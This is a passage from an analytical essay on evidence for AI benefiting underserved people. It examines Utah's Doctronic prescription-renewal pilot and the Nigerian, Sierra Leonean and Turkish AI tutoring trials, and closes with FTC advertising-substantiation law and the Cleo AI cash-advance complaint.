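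Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how often the reviewing doctors agreed and what users complained about. It must also report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". This is a weak way to find harm, because a patient who is hospitalized may never tell a service that renewed their prescription for $4.

### The case from access

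In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic argues that software could ease the effects of Utah's shortage of clinicians by handling routine prescription renewals. Of the state's 29 counties, 24 are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and some have no providers at all. Patients wait weeks or travel far, and some run out of medicine. Renewals also take up doctors' time, although many doctors approve them without speaking to the patient. Doctronic argues that with software handling routine renewals, patients would get their medicine sooner and doctors could see more people.

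Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. These figures do not measure what easier renewal would achieve. The first covers every reason for missing medicine, including forgetting it or disliking the side effects. The 30%, as Pavelle explained it, includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a quicker renewal would not help them.

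The service could also help fewer underserved people than the shortage suggests. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but someone who has never seen a doctor has no prescription to renew. The underserved people it could reach are those who once saw a prescriber and cannot easily get back to one.

Some of them have other options. Doctronic sells video visits with a doctor for $39, and it has more than 100 doctors in Utah. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber. Doctors could also prescribe for a year at a time, which can save them two hours a day, according to an American Medical Association article cited in the proposal. For many users, the benefit is probably that a renewal costs $35 less than a video visit and takes minutes. That is useful, but it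 is a smaller benefit than bringing care to people who had none.

### What agreement with doctors shows

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its system's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. The study's authors include the company's two founders, Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. Deseret News (2026) reported the treatment figure as the company's statement that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time.

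The study did not test renewals. An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, whereas the risk in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor chose the drug. The gap between the two percentages is also odd, because the diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the treatment plans in only four. Different diagnoses can lead to the same advice, such as rest and fluids for two kinds of viral infection, but the researchers must also have judged alignment fairly loosely.

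Results for the first five months of actual renewals came out in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors thought that was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in the rest. Doctronic's own doctors made all these judgments. The table converts the percentages to cases per 1,000.

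| What the system did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Declined and passed the case on | Agreed | 193 |
| Declined and passed the case on | Too cautious | 87 |

The system and the doctor therefore agreed in about 85% of cases. A system that renewed everything would have agreed in about 74%, if the doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in cases where they called the system too cautious. So the system does distinguish between cases, but the 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds because doctors approve most renewals anyway.

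Doctronic also reported that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Renewals that the first doctor approved got no second review, which might have found mistakes. By October the company was publicly citing 97% agreement with human doctors, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac in the newsletter Nonalgorithmic. If this is the same measure, agreement with a single doctor was 91%.

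The reviewing doctors also judged each case on the information the system had gathered. Their agreement is evidence that the system draws sensible conclusions from the patient's answers, but not that it asked the right questions, that the patient answered correctly or that the patient did well on the drug. If a woman's kidneys have begun to fail and she doesn't know it, the system and the doctor may both wrongly approve her renewal. Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation already on the screen, as Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

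The review can also miss later changes to the system. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called some refusals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would then come from an older version of the system. The company also has a financial reason to make this change, since a few minutes of a doctor's time costs more than $4.

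### What happened to 2,317 requests

In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, people made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most about a quarter.

This is hard to reconcile with the 72% unless the two figures count different things. The 72% probably covers only requests that reached a medical decision, while the 2,317 may include people whose identity the system could not confirm, whose medicine was not on the list or who gave up. The lower figure matters more for the access claim, because a patient who never reaches a medical decision gets no renewal from the AI, even if it would have approved her. Some of these patients may have had their renewal from a Doctronic doctor instead, in which case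 the service still worked for them, though the AI did not do what the waiver was for.

The data also include 13 renewals with a safety concern in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If these came from the roughly 600 completed renewals, they make up about 2%, similar to the 3% that neither doctor found appropriate in the first five months. Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is compatible with these cases, particularly as a doctor was checking renewals before they went out during the first phase. But the 13 cases are a reason to be careful about removing that check. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

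None of these numbers measures benefit. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits". It had chosen to collect safety data first and to look later at health, costs and effects on particular groups of patients. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

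Testing safety first is reasonable, but it means that Utah granted the waiver based on an access claim that it planned to test last.

### The medical board's objection

The state signed the agreement in October 2025, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises it on licensing doctors, learned of it only once the system was in use. On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. Doctors use renewals to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the patient still needs the drug, and a patient who keeps renewing without these checks may spend years on the wrong treatment. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press, speaking personally, that patients' circumstances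 have often changed when they come back after six months.

The state refused a day later. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal, and was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board should have acted through a public meeting instead of a letter.

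The reply is a good defence of the first phase but a much weaker one of the third, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor looking at them. That was the board's real worry. The board's argument also has a gap, because it describes renewal as a doctor ought to do it, while Doctronic's proposal describes many renewals as they actually happen, with no contact between doctor and patient. The main question in the state's next document was which of the two the AI should have to match.

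The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office before approval.

### Health records and the choice of standard

Doctronic can check which medicines a patient has collected, but it may not have access to the patient's blood tests or doctor's notes. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials did not show the system had access to either. Nonalgorithmic quotes their objection to relying on automatic referral: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

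The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain those records. It set out three options:

- **A:** Doctronic may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's records, or if the patient accepts a free video visit with one of its doctors.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps, but a patient who declines can still get the renewal after giving a reason.
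- **C:** Nothing changes.

The office recommended B, arguing mainly that A would hold the AI to a standard that other ways of getting a renewal do not meet. Pharmacists give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met, and busy practices approve requests in batches without much review. If the state tolerates missing records in those cases, it needs a reason to forbid them for the AI.

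The memorandum is unusually frank about the weakness of this comparison. An emergency doctor without records can still examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know her. Old records also matter most in long-term illness, where the question is what has changed over time. Doctronic renews long-term medicines.

The office answered that the medicine list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results on file before patients can renew the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test within 30 days of first renewing chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors set by blood test. The extra rules are sensible, but they suggest that records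 matter for more of the list than the recommendation assumes.

Option A would also have reduced access less than the office implied. A patient with no records could still get her medicine by accepting a free video call, so the option would shut out only people who refuse the call or cannot make one. The greater burden would fall on Doctronic, which would have to pay a doctor for each call and might reply that this would make a $4 service unsustainable. The memorandum contains no estimate of either effect.

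Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration, so an injured patient may have had no easy way to claim against that insurance.

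### Who pays for caution, and who bears the risk

Two general arguments lie behind the dispute over records. The first is that waiting for better evidence also harms people, because some go without medicine in the meantime, and they are harder to see than a patient harmed by a bad renewal. The memorandum makes this argument, insisting that any safety analysis must also count the harm that better access prevents. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a medical journal article, likewise accepts that cost and shortages of clinicians can get in the way of renewals.

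The argument is sound, but how much it supports depends on who uses the service. Let q be the share of users who would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and b the average benefit to each of them. The other users would have renewed through a clinician, and r is the average harm each suffers from losing that check. Leaving aside the time and money people save, the service does more good than harm if

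q × b > (1 − q) × r

If half of the users would have gone without, b only has to be larger than r. If 5% would have, b has to be more than 19 times r. If users resemble Utah adults in general, and everyone without a primary care provider would have gone without, then q is 22% and b has to be more than about 3.5 times r. The second assumption is generous, since people without a provider can also turn to a pharmacist or a video visit.

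Supporters could reasonably say that b is much larger than r, because stopping a heart-failure drug is dangerous for most people who need it, while a missed check harms only the few whose condition has changed. But nobody has published an estimate of q. The memorandum refers to an "unknown self-selection bias" among users, which means the state does not know whom the service reaches.

The second argument is that a lower standard for the underserved moves risk onto them. Public Citizen wrote to the office that shortages of medical staff "cannot justify weakening foundational safeguards", and that the public evidence for such systems came largely from simulations, company papers and different settings. Patients without a regular doctor gain the most from access, but they are also the most exposed to the system's mistakes, because they have no doctor who might notice a mistaken renewal and the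 $4 renewal may be their only check.

For people without a doctor, an unchecked renewal will usually still be safer than no medicine, but the state doesn't have to limit them to those two options. It could, for example, require a free video visit for them and let patients who have a doctor renew automatically, with a copy sent to their practice. This would give the most protection to the people with the least backup, but it would also add a step for people whom extra steps have kept from their medicine.

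### The federal regulator and the October pilots

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Several legal scholars cited by Public Citizen think software like Doctronic's is probably a medical device and needs federal scrutiny. The FDA's position somewhat resembles Upstart's no-action letter, but without the reporting duties. The FDA could also change its position without notice, and Doctronic's agreement with Utah would not protect the company if that happened.

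Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available on 19 November. The programme now also includes Legion Health and August AI, which have agreements for renewals, and Expect Fitness, which has one for physical therapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the exercises as care after childbirth.

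The largest step came on 5 October, when the state announced that Nolla Health could use AI to diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription. The company can prescribe only approved creams and gels. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then reviews a weekly sample. By the rule of thumb above, 100 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. That rate is more tolerable for acne cream than for blood thinners, but the access argument is also weaker, since going without acne treatment for a few weeks is rarely dangerous.

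The state seems to have learned from its experience with Doctronic. Its contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Doctronic's original agreement had no such clause. The new contract also provides for outside auditors, approved by the office, to check Nolla's results on anonymised data. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's programme, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

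### What sandboxes have achieved

Supporters of sandboxes promise that useful products will reach people sooner and that regulators will learn something. There is some evidence that sandboxes help companies. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that firms that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital than comparable firms that had not. But the study did not measure whether customers were better off.

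The clearest results in Utah so far are changes to the pilots' rules. The state dropped flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list, required 250 checks for each group of medicines, and wrote stricter liability terms for the next company. These are improvements, and the office might not have seen the need for them without running the pilots. But most of them came from critics who read the published agreement, and a state could invite such criticism before a launch.

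Other states are copying the model before Utah has results on whether it helps patients. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

Measuring benefit would not be especially difficult. The office could have Doctronic randomly assign applicants to the AI service or to their usual doctor or pharmacist, then count gaps in each person's pharmacy records. If 30% of people using the usual route go without medicine for a week or more, and the service would cut that to 25%, the formula used for the Nairobi trial gives a sample of about 2,500 people, half in each group. That is only slightly more than the number of requests Doctronic received in nine months. But if the AI still completed only one request in four, the trial would have to be much larger.

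## AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria

One-to-one teaching usually helps pupils a great deal, but few school systems can afford it. Supporters of AI tutoring hope a chatbot can do some of a private tutor's work for children whose families could never hire one. In mid-2024 a World Bank team, supported by the Mastercard Foundation, tested this in Benin City, the capital of Edo State in southern Nigeria. The underserved group in this case was teenagers in public schools, where achievement is very low. They used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

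### The after-school sessions

The team chose nine public schools that had computer labs and invited all the schools' first-year senior secondary students, who are about 15 years old. Just over half signed up, and the team chose among them by lottery. From 3 June to 11 July 2024, those selected could stay after school twice a week for a 90-minute English session. The other applicants had only their normal lessons.

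About 30 students attended each session, two to a computer. The teacher gave them a prompt on a topic from that term's English course. The prompt told Copilot to act as a tutor, to use names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria, and to make students think instead of giving them answers. Each pair then talked freely with the chatbot while the teacher walked around, kept them on task and helped them spot its mistakes. The session ended with a class discussion. The teachers had three days of training and did not give lessons themselves.

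On average, students attended 72% of the sessions, or about 13 hours. Flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept some away, according to the World Bank, and power cuts and internet failures interrupted sessions. Many students struggled to create accounts in the first weeks. Some teachers let in students who had lost the lottery for places, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

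### The missing students

The lottery included 1,328 students, but only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. The main analysis also required an earlier exam mark, which left 654 students, so the remaining winners and losers may no longer be comparable. Losers who took a test after six weeks without any programme may have been unusually keen, which would make the trial understate the benefit. The trial would overstate it if winners who were doing badly stayed away, which may also have happened.

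One way to account for this is to discard the best scores from the group with more test-takers until the response rates match, then repeat the process, discarding the worst scores instead. The true effect should lie between the two results. The researchers report a range of 0.26 to 0.33 standard deviations, which would mean the missing students make little difference to the estimate.

That range looks too narrow. The main analysis includes 52% of the winners and 46% of the losers, so the method should discard about 12% of the winners' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, discarding the top or bottom 12% shifts the average by about 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers refined their range by accounting for each student's school, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

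They also gave more weight to students who resembled those who were missing, which lowered the gain in English from 0.24 to 0.19 and the gain on the school's own exam from 0.21 to 0.13. The programme probably helped, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

According to *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a separate World Bank team reran the analysis and confirmed the published figures. This check did not address the missing students, but the package includes the data, so outside researchers can examine that problem themselves.

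### What the students gained

The final test was multiple-choice, and students took it without a computer. Most questions were on English, and the rest on basic digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students also sat their school's usual end-of-year English exam. The intervals below come from the standard errors in the World Bank paper.

| Measure | Gain in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
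| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| English questions | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| AI questions | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 |

The headline figure of 0.31 is for the whole test, which also covered AI. Students who spent six weeks with a chatbot, including a first session on its risks, will naturally know more about AI than students who did not. The gain of 0.24 in English is the better figure for a programme meant to teach English. It would move a student from 50th place in a class of 100 to about 40th.

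The school exam is the best evidence that students learned more than how to pass the researchers' test, because the schools ran it themselves and it covered far more than the topics from the six weeks. But students sat it on 12 July, the day after the last session, and nobody has reported whether the gain lasted into the next school year.

Much of the result depends on one school. Without Idia College, the largest, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.32. The researchers attribute the drop to losing a third of their sample. A smaller sample widens the interval, but it would not normally halve the estimate. By a rough calculation, the gain at Idia was about 0.6. That may be luck, or the school may have run the sessions unusually well. A government planning to expand the programme would want to know which.

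### What it cost

The programme cost about $48 per student. The paper puts the marginal cost of adding one more student at $9, but its budget table gives variable costs of $27 per student, and the paper does not explain the difference. Neither figure includes electricity or school buildings, and the budget counts only six weeks' wear on the computers.

The researchers estimate that better English would raise students' wages by 14%, and that the programme would return $161 to $260 for every dollar spent. The calculation assumes that a gain measured within a day or so of the last session would raise earnings for 40 years. It also uses Kenyan data on how wages rise with skill, because the researchers had none for Nigeria.

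A more cautious measure is the learning-adjusted year, which equals a year's learning in a high-performing country such as Singapore. The programme produced between 0.6 and 1.9 of these years per $100, where the upper figure assumes that the gain lasts for the students' three remaining school years. The best programmes produce more than three, according to *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023), a comparison of education programmes. The Edo programme therefore looks like good value but not the best available.

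### Who gained most

The researchers found larger gains among girls, students with better earlier marks and students from better-off homes. On the whole test, students with average earlier marks gained about 0.31, compared with about 0.16 for those one standard deviation below average and 0.46 for those one standard deviation above. The researchers heard that students from poorer homes were often using a computer for almost the first time, which may have slowed them down.

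Girls gained about 0.38, while boys showed no detectable gain. Only about 165 boys took the test, so this is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears. One of the nine schools admitted only girls and had already been doing worse than the others, so the difference may partly reflect differences between schools. The World Bank nevertheless presented the result as a sign that the programme could narrow the gap between girls and boys.

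The results for weaker and poorer students matter more than the average result for a claim about the underserved. All the students in the trial were badly served compared with students in rich countries, and the programme helped them on average, but it helped those furthest behind in class the least. A government could reasonably accept a wider gap if the weakest students still gain something, and the estimates suggest that they did. But it should not expect the programme to help them catch up with their classmates.

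The trial also left out many of the students with the greatest needs. It covered city schools with computer labs, and students had to volunteer to stay late. Students who had to work after school could attend less often, and the trial did not include teenagers who had already left school. The volunteers do not seem to have been stronger students than their classmates, since their marks were slightly better in one term and slightly worse in the next.

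### Two years of schooling in six weeks

The trial became famous for the claim that students gained "1.5 to 2 years" of ordinary schooling. The conversion to years uses a method that David Evans and Fei Yuan proposed in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (2019) to make results easier for policymakers to understand. They found that students in a group of low- and middle-income countries gain between 0.15 and 0.21 standard deviations of literacy in a normal school year.

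Dividing the trial's gains by those two figures gives the years in the table below. The answer depends on which of the trial's results is used, as well as on the assumed yearly gain.

| Result | If a normal year teaches 0.21 | If a normal year teaches 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test (0.31) | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| English questions (0.24) | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| School's own English exam (0.21) | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |
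| Whole test without the largest school (0.16) | 0.7 years | 1.0 year |

In the published "1.5 to 2" years, 1.5 is the figure for the English questions and 2 is the figure for the whole test, so the range is not a margin of uncertainty. Both figures assume that a normal year teaches about 0.16. If the calculation uses the full range of 0.15 to 0.21 and includes the confidence interval, the gain in English is equivalent to between half a year and two and a half years.

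Another problem with the whole-test figure is that it divides a score that includes knowledge of chatbots by the amount of literacy that schools normally teach. The method also compares standard deviations from two different groups. The yearly figure comes from people with different amounts of schooling, whose scores probably vary widely. The trial's students were all in the same year at nine schools in one city, so their scores probably varied less. If so, the same improvement in English counts as more standard deviations in the trial, and therefore as more years.

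The Center for Global Development found a similar distortion in 2026 when it ranked 85 results from reading programmes. A study in Yemen ranked fifth by standardised effect but 58th by the number of extra words children could read per minute.

The researchers also estimated that each day of attendance added about 0.03 standard deviations, and from this they calculated that a full school year with perfect attendance could add 2.2. By the paper's own conversion, that would equal about 14 years of schooling. Learning would almost certainly slow well before then, and six weeks of data are not enough to determine when.

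The gain is still impressive when compared directly with the results of other trials. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies*, found that the median effect on learning in 96 randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries was 0.10 standard deviations, and that a quarter of the effects were above 0.23. The gain of 0.24 in English would fall in roughly the top quarter. The Edo researchers advise readers to treat such comparisons as rankings rather than exact quantities, a caution missing from the headline about years of schooling.

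### Extra lessons or AI?

The trial compared students who stayed after school with students who did not. The first group got about 13 more hours of English, in a supervised room with a partner, a computer and a chatbot. A teacher who spent those hours on grammar exercises would probably have produced some of the gain, but the trial cannot show how much.

In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, the researchers acknowledge that the results reflect the "full package" and that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone". They still think the chatbot played a central part, because other tutoring programmes in the region often had smaller groups and more hours but much smaller effects. They add that human tutoring tends to achieve little unless a tutor works with one student or a small group, and these sessions had about 30 students per room.

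This argument is reasonable, but the programmes it compares had different students and tests. The Edo gain could also be larger for reasons other than AI. For example, the test may have closely matched the sessions, although the school exam result suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

The trial made the right comparison for a minister choosing between this programme and nothing, but not for one choosing between chatbots and more teaching hours. The researchers suggest that a future trial could add a group of students tutored by a teacher without technology. Such a group might have been cheap to include in Edo, since the tutors' stipends and transport cost only about $3 per student.

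### The Turkish experiment

An experiment in Türkiye shows how practising with a chatbot can go wrong. Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with nearly a thousand high-school students over four maths sessions. A teacher first reviewed a topic, and students then practised problems in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes, and others could also use a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The rest had a version that gave hints written by teachers and was told not to reveal the answer. Everyone then sat an exam without help.

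| | Practice problems, compared with books and notes | Exam without AI, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Students with the plain chatbot seem to have relied on it too heavily. It solved many of the practice problems for them, so they got more right but learned less. Practice scores, like the better clinical notes in Nairobi, were a misleading process measure.

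The hints largely prevented the harm, which supports the Edo team's decision to write prompts that held back answers. But students with the hints did no better in the exam than students with books and notes. All three groups had the same amount of time, so the comparison measures the effect of an AI tutor without extra hours of study. Four sessions of maths may be too few to judge, and a tutor could help more where students have no good textbook or nobody at home can explain the work.

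Other experiments broadly support the view that how students use a chatbot matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six experiments that randomly steered students towards better ways of using the same tool. Later scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In Türkiye, the difference between the two chatbots was 0.18. Contractor and Reyes also describe the Chinese study mentioned earlier, in which homework improved and exam results fell. The loss was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time as their classmates on homework did no worse.

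Students can sometimes learn from AI without restrictions on how they use it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed half of them to use any AI tool. On a test without AI a week later, that half scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the others. Only 9% of those who used a chatbot relied on it purely to do the work for them. But these were students at a selective American college, and the gain may not carry over to a 15-year-old who struggles to read the chatbot's replies.

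### Trials with equal teaching time

The best evidence so far on disadvantaged pupils comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Gemini in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools, run by researchers from Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for pupils who learn least. They randomly chose 24 of 48 maths classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons, so both groups had the same amount of maths.

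Pairs of pupils shared a tablet, and Gemini ran in a mode that guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests. Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. This is strong evidence against the idea that such gains come only from extra lessons. But the interval is wide, and the gain could also be partly due to the tablets, the work in pairs or the support worker stationed at every school.

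Google announced the result as "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years" of typical progress (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Dividing 0.26 by 0.21 and 0.15, the yearly gains that Evans and Yuan found for literacy rather than maths, gives these figures. Applying the same method to the whole interval around 0.26 gives anything from about seven weeks to more than three years.

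As in Edo, stronger pupils gained most. The effect was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation of earlier maths ability, so a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledged this, saying that new classroom technology often widens gaps and that better AI alone would not fix the problem.

Trials that compare AI with human tutoring are rarer.

| Trial | What the comparison group got | Result with AI |
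|---|---|---|
| Edo State, English | No extra lessons | +0.24 standard deviations |
| Sierra Leone, maths | The same number of lessons, without Gemini | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Low-income US school district, maths | Human tutors without AI | 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |
| Five UK secondary schools, maths | Human tutors, by online chat | 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems |

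*Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* summarises the American trial, in which about 1,800 pupils in a poor district all had human tutors and some of those tutors received AI suggestions on how to respond. This trial comes closest to measuring what AI adds to extra teaching that disadvantaged pupils already receive. The benefit was modest.

Google and the maths platform Eedi ran the British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), with 165 students. A Google model drafted each message, and an expert tutor revised it until satisfied. Students with this help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while those whose tutors worked without AI solved 60.7%. Because the trial was small and an expert checked every message, it does not show that the model could safely teach alone. None of these trials gave poor pupils the same extra hours with either a chatbot or an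 ordinary teacher, a comparison that would answer the objection to the Edo result.

Getting pupils to use the software is a separate difficulty. In Edo and Sierra Leone, pupils used AI at fixed times with a teacher in the room. Google's researchers noted that only about 5% of people typically take up educational software when it is voluntary, but 69% of pupils in their trial reached the target of 12 hours. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford centre for research on tutoring, said that solid research did not yet show that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States. She said children there were mostly not staying with the programs long enough to benefit.

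### How others have used the result

The World Bank has done the most to promote this result. It told policymakers that traditional methods alone could not solve the learning crisis, and that expanding such programmes would need "serious investment" in computers, electricity and internet access. The claim of benefit is used here to argue for public spending, whereas in Utah it was used to argue for a waiver.

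Later accounts of the figure have left out some of its conditions. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's website lists the World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* with a summary that puts the gain at 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. The summary mentions teacher guidance but not that the comparison group had no extra lessons. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that students could make "years' worth of academic progress in just weeks". *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* repeated the two-year figure and described the teachers' role as minimal, although the World Bank team considered it critical.

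The Edo paper also helped to make the case for the next trial, in Sierra Leone. Google's report on that trial, which the Gates Foundation and Google.org supported, cites the paper as evidence that well-designed AI can give pupils effective personal support. Sierra Leone's education minister, Conrad Sackey, then welcomed the trial in his country as "strong evidence" that carefully designed AI can improve learning. The Sierra Leone trial supports that claim better than the Edo trial does, because its comparison classes had the same amount of teaching.

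The $48 figure from Edo does not include the cost of building a computer lab, because the team chose schools that already had one. A government using that figure to budget for rural schools without computers or reliable electricity, whose pupils are among the most underserved, would need to fund a lab before anything else.

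## Advertising law as a check on benefit claims

A company selling an AI product can usually choose not to run a trial like the World Bank's in Edo. In the United States, though, it needs some evidence before it advertises a factual claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, can ask to see that evidence.

### Evidence before the claim

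In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) required advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. Lawyers call this basis substantiation. The FTC reasoned that a factual claim implies the company has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company that makes a claim without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

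The evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. If the invented lender advertises that it approves 75% more applicants, its approval records are enough, unless people would reasonably take the claim to mean that it serves those who could not borrow before. It would then need evidence of that too. If it advertises that "studies show" its borrowers are better off, it must have such studies. If it says only that its loans improve people's finances, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts think reasonable. The lender's 300-person trial would probably be too small.

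These factors conflict for health tools. A false claim can hurt patients, which is a reason to demand strong evidence, but few companies could pay for a trial as large as the Nairobi researchers thought necessary.

The FTC usually starts with a private letter asking for the evidence behind a claim, and it can follow up with a formal demand. It does not first have to find anyone the claim has harmed. If later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC will often decide not to sue, but that evidence does not excuse a company that had none when it advertised.

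### Cleo AI's cash advances

Cleo AI runs a phone app that advances small sums to people who are short of money before payday. One of its video ads showed a woman whose bank balance would not cover her bills, and offered up to $250 "today". Another showed someone who no longer had to ask a friend for a loan.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), an AI model used each applicant's bank data to decide whether to offer an advance and how much. The app at first told those who qualified only that they were eligible. It showed them the amount after they subscribed to the Plus plan, at $5.99 a month, or the Builder plan, at $14.99.

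| What Cleo advertised | What customers got |
|---|---|
| Up to $250 with Plus | Most got under $45, and 0.3% of those who received an advance qualified for $250 |
| Up to $500 with Builder | Most got under $60; of those who also took Cleo's credit card and had their wages paid to Cleo, about 0.01% got $500 |
| Money "today" or "instantly" | Three to four working days, or up to 24 hours for an extra $3.99 to $9.99 |

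Cleo also capped first advances at $100 while its ads promised $250.

Small advances made the fixed charges expensive. Someone who pays $5.99 for the subscription and $3.99 for speed, gets $40 and repays it two weeks later has paid an annual percentage rate of about 650%. The same charges on $250 would come to about 104%. (Someone who takes several advances in a month spreads the subscription over all of them.)

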